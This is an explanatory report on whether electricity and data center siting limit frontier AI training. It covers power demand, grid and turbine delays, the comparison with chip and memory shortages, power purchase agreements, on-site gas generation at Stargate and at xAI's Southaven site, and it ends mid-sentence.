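# Energy Supply and Data Center Siting as a Chokepoint in AI Geopolitics

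## What does a frontier data center need, and what would make electricity a chokepoint?

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or frontier models, at sites that each draw as much electricity as a city. Few places can deliver that much power to one customer, and new power plants and lines often take longer to build than the data center. Electricity supply and site choice therefore affect which companies and countries can train such models. Both have become part of the rivalry between the United States and China, and have drawn in the Gulf states, which have energy to sell and want AI chips.

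### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house computers with chips designed for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest sites, treats neighbouring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometres apart. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design.

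Operators stack the chips in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall, because chips working on the same problem constantly exchange data, which is faster over short cables. Packing them this closely also concentrates their heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, and large cooling units outside the building release it into the air.

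GPUs use about 41% of the electricity that a frontier data center draws at peak load, according to Epoch AI. For every 100 watts the GPUs draw, the other parts of the server (ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips) draw another 53. Network switches and the machines that manage the servers raise the total by 14%, to about 174 watts. Cooling, lighting and the electricity lost as heat when transformers and power supplies change its voltage bring the total to about 244 watts, of which they make up almost 30%. These ratios come largely from the specifications of one Nvidia system, so a particular site may differ a good deal.

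Data center sizes are a common source of confusion because power is measured in two ways. IT power covers only the servers and the network between them, while total facility power adds cooling and losses. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, but utilities and company announcements often give the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default total of 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else, so a site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of IT power may need 1,200 to 1,400 MW of supply.

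### Training and inference

In training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Researchers measure the computation for both in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot answer around 10^14.

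In a training run, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, each waiting on results from others. Developers therefore want the chips in one place, with enough power to run them all at once. The chips also tend to pause and restart together, which strains the grid. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, server load in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, and operators are turning to batteries to smooth the swings.

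Inference is easier to spread across sites than training. One request occupies only a small part of a site, so a company can serve its users from many smaller data centers, which need not be nearby. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Because distance rules out so few locations, the availability of power does much to determine where companies build.

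Most AI computing is inference; *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates as high as 80 to 90%. Final training runs took under a quarter of the compute (computing power) that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai used for research and development, in estimates that Ostrovsky reports; experiments and abandoned models took the rest. A country's total power supply for AI therefore limits how many users its companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, while the size of its largest site limits how big a single training run can get, unless the developer links several sites.

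### Power, energy and the grid

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A site that draws 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 1 gigawatt-hour of energy every hour. Over a year at full load, that comes to 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, each 1,000 gigawatt-hours).

The grid is the network of power plants, lines and equipment that brings electricity to customers. Its operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment. Transmission lines carry electricity in bulk over long distances at high voltage, and transformers at substations lower the voltage for customers' use. A large data center usually has a substation next to it. A grid connection, which US rules call interconnection, is the permission and equipment that let a site draw power from the grid. A region can produce plenty of energy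 over a year and still be unable to supply a gigawatt customer, because its transmission lines are full or its plants have no spare capacity on the hottest summer afternoon.

### How large the need has become

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at once, close to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling.

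Actual use is lower. AI-focused data centers consumed 155 TWh in 2025, about 0.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average draw of roughly 18 GW. The gap exists partly because the 30 GW is a year-end figure in a year of fast growth, and partly because data centers seldom run at full capacity, averaging 60 to 80% of it according to Epoch AI.

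The total has grown since. In late November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks had a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79%. If the untracked chips use power at a similar rate, the world total is now above 40 GW, but the wide range makes this a rough guess.

For frontier training, the size of single sites matters more. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW, and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, took it in June 2026 with 946 MW. This growth is somewhat faster than the yearly doubling that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives for leading systems over an earlier period. The lead changes quickly. On 6 November 2026 the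 site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but by the end of the month Colossus 2 had passed it again. The table below lists the five largest known sites in late November, all of them in the United States. It gives compute in H100-equivalents (one is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip), and the last column divides compute by IT power.

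| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1.14 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 million |

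Epoch AI projected in September that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 MW in February 2027 and that three sites would then set records in 2028: Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana in January (1,676 MW), New Carlisle in March (1,925 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in May (2,263 MW). Each would have about half the power that the ten-month trend predicts. That may be an early sign of a slowdown, but the trend rests on six records over two years, and a single estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in power or by half a year in date. Epoch AI does not conclude that growth will slow.

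Forecasts of the power one training run will need exceed what the sites now under construction will supply. Tanner and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that training a single frontier model will take 5 GW by 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, and Epoch AI together forecast more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. No known site will supply even half of 5 GW in 2027, so either the runs will be smaller than Anthropic expected or developers will spread them over several sites.

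### From megawatts to FLOP

Power matters for AI because of the compute it supports. To estimate that compute, we can assume a 1 GW site spends 100 days on one training run.

1. With today's mix of chips, one H100-equivalent needs roughly 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the site holds about a million H100-equivalents.
2. Each performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Together they could perform 10^21.
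3. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If the run achieves 40% of their top speed, the site performs 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
4. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives a total of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.
5. One gigawatt over 2,400 hours is 2,400 gigawatt-hours, or 2.4 TWh.

The result is about 35 times the 10^26 FLOP of a typical recent frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 0.31 TWh to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP per terawatt-hour, close to the 1.5 × 10^27 in the example, which gives some confidence in the method.

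Several of the inputs are uncertain. The table above supports roughly a million chips per gigawatt, but it counts only IT power. Including cooling and losses lowers the figure to between 0.8 and 1 million for most of those sites. The energy total assumes that the site draws its full gigawatt throughout; at 60 to 80% of capacity, it would be 1.4 to 1.9 TWh. Chips run faster on lower-precision numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate because it believes most frontier training now runs at 8 bits. At that rate, the same site would reach nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP for the same electricity.

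Newer chips also raise the figure. The original Colossus site held 200,000 H100-equivalents on 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, or about 0.7 million per gigawatt. For Hyperion in January 2028, Epoch AI projects 3.7 million on 1,676 MW, or 2.2 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the general improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. The record for compute at a single site has therefore grown faster than the record for power, doubling every seven months. A developer with older chips also needs several times as much electricity for the same run, and a limit in megawatts allows more FLOP every year.

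Some government rules depend on this FLOP count. Compute governance means using control over compute, or knowledge of it, to steer how people develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how it can help policymakers see who builds what, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules. One tool is the compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. By the same calculation as above, a site of about 29 MW could perform that many operations in 100 days. A developer can therefore cross such a threshold at a site far smaller than the largest ones, and needs a gigawatt only to go well beyond the threshold or to reach it in days.

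### What would make electricity a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace, so withholding it stops the buyer. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) brought the idea to the centre of debates about economic coercion. It argues that a state with authority over the hubs of a global network can deny its adversaries access, which it calls the "chokepoint effect". It tests the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the gain as a bargaining advantage from a position in a network.

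Electricity has no such worldwide hub. Grids are national or regional, and events on one have little effect on a data center on another continent. Electricity could be a chokepoint only if it were scarce, someone were able to withhold it, and substitutes were slow to arrive. The later sections test these three conditions.

Electricity is a chokepoint only if it is scarce where and when a developer wants to build. AI uses 0.5% of the world's electricity, so it is not about to exhaust the global supply. But data centers of all kinds use more than a fifth of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. Electricity must also be the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits growth at a given time. If chips run short first, a new power plant won't add computing capacity. The International Energy Agency reports slow grid connections and,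 at the same time, a shortage of the memory that AI chips need. The next section examines which of the two limits growth more.

A utility, regulator or local council can refuse to connect a site, and a national government usually has more power than any of them to overrule decisions or ban projects. But a refusal matters little if the next county accepts the project, and a government can cut off only sites on its own territory, not a rival's data centers at home. Power equipment may be easier to withhold across borders. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, exposing supplier bottlenecks, and some data center transformers and power electronics depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

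Developers without a grid connection can build their own generators, move to another region or country, divide a training run between sites, or buy more efficient chips. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. It is less clear whether others can do this at ten times the size, because turbines are in short supply and a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Even a fairly short delay can leave a developer far behind. The capacity of the largest single site has been growing 2.3-fold a year, so a developer that starts level with the leader and waits twelve months for power ends up with less than half the leader's capacity.

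## Is electricity or the supply of chips the tighter limit on AI training?

Buyers had to wait for both electricity and chips in 2026, and which took longer depended on who was buying and where. US developers of gigawatt sites often waited for power, while Chinese developers mostly lacked chips. The evidence is more evenly balanced for the world's total compute, but a shortage of memory for AI chips will probably limit it more than any shortage of electricity until at least the end of 2027.

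The size of the largest site does not yet limit most training runs, since a 1 GW site could handle a run far bigger than today's typical one. Developers probably keep their runs smaller because they also want the chips for serving users and running experiments. Training therefore competes with those uses for a developer's total compute, and increasing that total requires both more chips and more powered data center space.

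### The case for electricity

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The usual reason given is that connecting a data center to the grid takes longer than building it. Engel, in *If electricity and data are the 'new oil'*, writes that a grid connection can take 4 to 10 years "in many regions", while developers plan and build an AI data center in 2 to 3. Engel runs the energy business of DNV, which advises on power projects, and gives no source for either range.

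Other evidence makes the upper half of that range believable in some places. A survey of 280 experts by the consultancy Turner & Townsend found waits of up to seven years in the United States, and 48% of respondents named access to power as the top constraint, according to Digital Watch's *Turner & Townsend report finds power access threatens AI data centre construction*. NS Energy reports International Energy Agency (IEA) findings that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Works in Progress reports that the median wait for a new US power plant is 55 months, up from under 20, and that in 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand.

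Subtracting one range from the other overstates the delay, though. Developers can apply for a connection long before they start building, and look for places where the queue is short. At Abilene, Texas, the first two buildings of OpenAI's Stargate project could run from a 200 MW substation that dated from 2022. The first building opened about 16 months after workers began clearing the land.

### Where the delay figures come from

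*Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) estimates that grid limits could delay around 20% of the data center capacity that developers plan to build worldwide by 2030. This is often misquoted as 20% of planned data centers being "at risk". IEA analysts compared the locations of upcoming data centers with local grid congestion, grid policy and connection times, then built scenarios for how many would connect late. The estimate covers data centers of all kinds, not only those used for AI training. It concerns delay, not cancellation, and doesn't give the length of the delay.

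Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimated in February that 30 to 50% of the global data center capacity due in 2026 will be late, according to its summary in Utility Dive (2026). It counted at least 16 GW due that year across roughly 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced, although construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) led with the top of the range, "as many as half". TechSpot (2026) later applied the estimate to US data centers, described them as "delayed or canceled", and gave the 11 GW figure as 16 GW.

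SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on the same market, rejects the estimate. It used software to identify construction sites in satellite images and found that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. If that is right, Sightline's count of construction was much too low and its forecast of delays probably too high. Sightline's 2025 data may be a better guide, since it covers projects that were already due. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were delayed, according to Latitude Media (2026). Sightline attributed the delays to local opposition and equipment shortages as well as power.

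### Epoch AI's case against

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) is the fullest argument that electricity will not hold the United States back. It disputes the common claim that China will win the AI race because it can build power plants and the United States can't. Epoch AI accepts that US power supply has been flat for decades but attributes this to flat demand. A shortage would have raised prices, but after inflation they barely moved in twenty years.

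Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, but tests its argument against a higher figure of 100 GW, about 10% of US peak capacity. Meeting that demand would require capacity to grow 2 to 3% a year, a rate the US last saw in the 1980s.

The first is natural gas. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and more than 30 GW by 2028. Together, the two companies would produce over 200 GW by 2030. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, and many of the turbines will go to other countries and customers.

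Solar power could add 200 GW over five years even if installations stayed at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year. Because panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather, Epoch AI cuts this to 40 GW of usable data center supply.

Curtailment contributes the most. Utilities build grids for the few hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that data centers could draw 76 GW from existing grids if they gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use, spread over about 85 hours, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%.

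The gas figure needs the largest reduction. In 2024, US customers accounted for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If they buy turbines in the same proportions, around 70 GW of the planned output through 2030 will stay in the country, and planners could rely on perhaps 55 GW of it. Adding 40 GW of solar and 76 GW from curtailment gives about 170 GW, well above 100 GW. If only half of each source became available, the total would be 85 GW, enough to cover Epoch AI's own forecast but not the harsher 100 GW test. The total also depends on curtailment, which Epoch AI acknowledges nobody has tried at this scale.

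Epoch AI concludes that power problems will "add months — but not years" to construction. It bases this on the arithmetic above and on the claim that companies that spend so much on chips will pay whatever the power costs.

### What a gigawatt costs

A 1 GW site uses 8.76 TWh in a year, which would cost about $0.7 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour, close to what large US industrial customers pay.

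The site itself costs far more than its electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of that data center, chips included, at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power. Total facility power is about 1.2 GW, so each gigawatt costs roughly $26 billion. Spread over five years, that is $5.2 billion a year, more than seven times the electricity bill, which makes electricity about 12% of the combined cost.

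Chips account for most of the capital cost of a frontier data center. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the chips cost about ten times as much as the power. Electricity for a 1 GW site running at 70% of capacity would cost around $0.5 billion a year, so the chips would cost about $5 billion a year. If they last four years, that comes to about $20 billion, or three-quarters of the total capital cost. This share depends heavily on the assumed lifetime, but chips cost more than electricity under any reasonable assumption.

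This is why an AI company can outbid almost anyone for power. If the price tripled to $240 per megawatt-hour, the yearly cost of the site would rise by about a quarter. An aluminium smelter, which spends a large part of its budget on electricity, would close first. Delay costs an AI company more than a high price does, because a finished site that sits idle for a year wastes $5.2 billion of capital, enough to cover the extra cost of triple-price electricity for more than three years.

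Spending more can speed up a project only where someone has something to sell. A developer can pay another customer for an early place in a turbine maker's queue, but the total number of turbines stays the same and the other customer waits longer. More spending will eventually lead to more factories, but it does little to shorten a regulator's review and can't buy a pipeline route that a state has refused.

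### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

The table gives the waits for the main equipment. The turbine figures are from Epoch AI's December 2025 article and run from order to operation. The transformer and switchgear figures are from Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Introl sells data center services and has some interest in making the market look tight, so its figures are weaker evidence, but they fit the IEA's 2025 finding that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

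| Equipment | Use | Large makers include | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | Big, efficient power plants | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 36 to 48 months |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | Smaller plants, often on site | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy | 18 to 24 months |
| Large transformers | Lowering grid voltage for the site | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Hyundai Electric | 128 to 144 weeks |
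| Switchgear | Routing current and cutting it off in a fault | Schneider Electric, Eaton, ABB | 45 to 80 weeks |

A transformer ordered today would arrive in about two and a half years, roughly as long as it takes to build the data center, so developers lose little time if they order early but a lot if they change their plans. In late 2025, GE Vernova's turbine backlog already ran into 2028. The company said that only a small part of it came from data centers, so AI companies are queuing behind utilities. But at Siemens Energy, AI accounted for 65% of the most recent orders.

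Small simple-cycle turbines, some derived from jet engines, are the quicker choice. They can cost over 50% more than combined-cycle turbines, but the previous calculation suggests AI companies will be willing to pay the premium. Even so, the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to serve data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building.

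### Chips and memory

Chip production has its own bottlenecks because a few companies control each step. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced AI processors. Each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. In advanced packaging, TSMC or another company mounts the processor and memory together on one base. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips, and new factories take years to build and equip.

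In its 2026 update, the IEA reported that bottlenecks had tightened in both advanced chip manufacturing and energy supply chains. It singled out a memory shortage that had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. These bottlenecks have made the IEA's faster growth scenarios less likely, but its central forecast still has electricity use by all data centers roughly doubling, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030.

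A shortage of chips alone would leave powered buildings empty, while a shortage of power alone would leave chips piling up in warehouses. Empty buildings are rare. According to the property firm CBRE, vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, with 10.9 GW in place (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*). But customers often lease space before it is built, so low vacancy could reflect fear of a shortage as well as an actual shortage.

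At least one company has bought chips faster than it can power them. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs in 2026, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, and was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies have been looking for sites of just 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects lag. Both cases point to a shortage of large sites with power. The second also shows that the country has not run out of electricity, since small amounts are still for sale.

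The two limits also affect each other. A power shortage increases demand for newer chips because they do more computation per watt, and these chips need the scarcest memory.

### Stargate: announced and delivered

Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, shows the gap between plans and working sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the project's seven US sites in April. It projected more than 9 GW of total facility power by 2029 and found 0.3 GW running, all at Abilene.

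| Site | Planned power (GW) | Power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Local utility, with batteries |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Mostly new generation and storage built for the site |
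| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Probably grid |

Epoch AI first estimated Abilene at 0.6 GW, then halved the figure after Oracle mentioned that only 200 MW of IT power was in use. The third and fourth buildings had looked finished in satellite images but were not yet running, so estimates based on such images can overstate how much capacity is operating.

Abilene has since grown quickly. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came into use around 1 November, although Oracle has not confirmed this. If so, Stargate would have about 1.2 GW running in the United States, an eighth of the plan. The remaining sites with projected dates are all due in the last quarter of 2028.

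Abilene supports the claim that delays last months. In late 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach 1 GW of total power in July 2026. It probably reached that level between mid-September and the start of November, two to four months late. Power may not have caused the delay, since the on-site plant looked complete in March and the large substation in July, when workers were still fitting out the last four buildings.

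The New Mexico site is a harder test. It will run on fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, so it needs a new pipeline. The state twice refused the proposed route, and the pipeline has slipped to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In July, the Russian news site ServerNews (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis thought gas problems could delay the whole site by a year or two. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which would let it postpone payments if events outside its control keep the site from opening in 2028. Oracle insists that the project is on schedule (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Nobody can know until 2028 whether it is right, but Oracle would have had little reason to send the notice if it expected no delay.

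Other sites have had problems with utilities and regulators. In August, a problem with the utility forced OpenAI to delay a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast that would use three times as much electricity as Atlanta (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). ServerNews reported in October that the Wisconsin site may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because the regulator has not yet approved the equipment that would connect it. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* finds that Stargate's own power plants, which OpenAI hoped would save time, have run into unexpected problems. This weakens a key part of Epoch AI's argument, which relies on such plants to get around slow grids.

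Announcements have moved further ahead of construction. In August OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, larger than the seven Stargate sites combined, from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Sightline lists 190 GW of data centers announced since 2024, nine times the total power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. The lists differ in scope, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much remains unbuilt.

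Some of the gap will never close, and power won't always be the reason. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but Microsoft took a 900 MW site next door, so the capacity went to another company. Money could also run short. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in a single quarter of 2026 and had negative free cash flow of $5 billion, so a late site hurts it more than its richer rivals. But an August analysis of Anthropic's expansion, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier companies.

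### Where and when each limit binds

For a US developer that wants a gigawatt or more at one site before 2029, power is usually the tighter limit. The holdup is typically a pipeline, a substation or a regulator's decision affecting that site, and rarely a national shortage of energy. By then the developer has committed too much money to the site to move cheaply. Companies can avoid this by ordering equipment early or finding a site with spare grid capacity, as happened with Abilene's first buildings.

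Memory will probably limit worldwide compute more than electricity does until at least the end of 2027. A chip without power in Memphis can run in another state or country, subject to export rules, and the small sites that OpenAI and Anthropic want would be enough for inference and many experiments. Moving chips takes time, so power shortages still slow the growth of total compute, but choosing different sites cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

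The chip limit is clearest in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

After 2028, which limit is tighter could change. By then, turbine makers will have expanded, new transmission lines will have had time to open, and the memory shortage may have eased. If chip output recovers first, electricity will become the tighter limit in more places, and the countries that started building power plants and transmission lines in 2026 will have the advantage.

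## How do AI companies get power faster than the grid can supply it?

Companies that cannot wait for an ordinary grid connection have four main alternatives. They can sign a contract for a power plant's output, generate electricity at the site, accept occasional power cuts in return for an earlier connection, or divide a training run among smaller sites. Each removes a different cause of delay, so a large project often needs more than one.

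### Power purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract, often for 15 to 20 years, to buy electricity from a particular plant. It gives the buyer a predictable price and the plant's owner a promise of income, which persuades banks to finance construction or repairs.

Some of these contracts increase a region's electricity supply, because the owner would not have built the plant or kept it open without a buyer. If the plant would have run anyway, the contract mostly changes who has a right to its output. The utilities that used to buy that power must then look elsewhere, and any shortage of power plants in the region remains.

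The contracts also differ in whether any electricity changes hands. Under a physical contract, the seller delivers power to the buyer, either over a private line or across the public grid. Under a financial contract, often called a virtual power purchase agreement, the two sides only exchange money. The plant sells its output on the wholesale market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If they agree on $70 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the plant $20 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $50, and the plant pays the buyer $20 when it is $90. The buyer's data center, which may be in another state, still gets its electricity from the local utility. The contract steadies the company's costs and may help to get a plant built, but it does not give the data center a grid connection.

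Three nuclear deals show how much the details matter. The last column gives the timetables the companies had announced by the end of 2025.

| Buyer | Plant and owner | Size (MW) | Signed | Effect on supply | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania (Constellation) | 835 | September 2024 | Restarts a reactor that closed in 2019 | Restart in 2027, a year earlier than first planned |
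| Meta | Clinton, Illinois (Constellation) | 1,121 | June 2025 | Supports a working reactor and adds 30 MW to it | Starts in June 2027 |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Talen) | 1,920 | June 2025 | Buys from working reactors | Full volume by 2032 |

The deals cover almost 3.9 GW, but only about 0.87 GW of that is new. This count may understate the value of Meta's contract, because the contract replaces a state subsidy that ends in 2027 and the plant nearly closed a decade ago. But the plant's electricity will keep going to the local grid, not to a Meta building.

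Amazon first tried to bypass the grid. In 2024 it bought a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant and planned to take power directly from the reactors. Federal regulators rejected a request to enlarge that direct supply, so most of the electricity under Amazon's 2025 contract will travel over the grid.

New wind and solar farms are quicker to build than reactors. Google has contracted for more than 6,200 MW of new generation and capacity on the Texas grid, and says that placing new supply beside its data centers reduces the need for new infrastructure. Data centers can count on less than that total, because the companies selling to Google mostly build wind, solar and batteries. In its estimate of US supply, Epoch AI counted only a fifth of solar capacity as usable by data centers. If the same fraction applied to all 6,200 MW, about 1,240 MW would be usable.

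AI companies can easily afford to pay extra for such contracts, since power is a small share of their costs, but creditworthiness is a bigger hurdle. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, utilities hesitate to sign very large agreements and build the lines for them because demand for AI could fall or a young company could go bankrupt. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger partners to build their data centers.

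### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection and the wait for new power lines by generating power on site, also called behind-the-meter generation. They install gas turbines, engines or fuel cells next to the data center and connect them to a gas pipeline. Small trailer-mounted turbines can be running within months. A permanent plant takes longer because of the wait for turbines.

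A rough calculation shows why developers accept the higher cost. If a 1 GW site installs 1.5 GW of generators, to have spare capacity, at $2.5 million per megawatt, they would cost $3.75 billion, or $0.75 billion a year over five years. If the turbines burn 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour and gas costs $4 per million Btu, fuel adds $0.35 billion a year. The total is $1.1 billion a year, compared with about $0.7 billion for grid power. Over five years the developer pays an extra $2 billion, which it recovers if the site opens about five months sooner. The equipment and gas prices are round assumptions, and maintenance would add to the total, but even at twice the extra cost, the developer would break even by opening nine months sooner.

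Most developers treat on-site power as a temporary source until they can connect to the grid. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, planned to move it to the grid eventually, and that xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis already drew on the grid for most of the day, using its own generators only at peak times. Once a site is connected, its generators become backup and allow it to cut its grid use on request.

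Off-grid power is harder to build at larger sizes because a gigawatt of gas generation needs a major pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. By April 2026, two Stargate sites each had plans for at least 2 GW, but neither is running yet.

### xAI's turbines in Southaven

The best-known case is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. xAI, now SpaceXAI, installed turbines there to power Colossus 2.

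The US Clean Air Act requires companies to get a permit before building or operating a major source of pollution. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt as mobile and temporary because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI began with 18 turbines that summer. By June 2026 it had 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), which cites court filings.

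In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint covers 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The complaint alleges that xAI installed them without permits in the last five months of 2025, and that they could emit up to about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, says the turbines could also emit up to 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and that the plant is half a mile from the nearest homes. These emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates, not measurements. In a separate class action, residents say that nearly constant noise makes them lose sleep and lowers the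 value of their homes.

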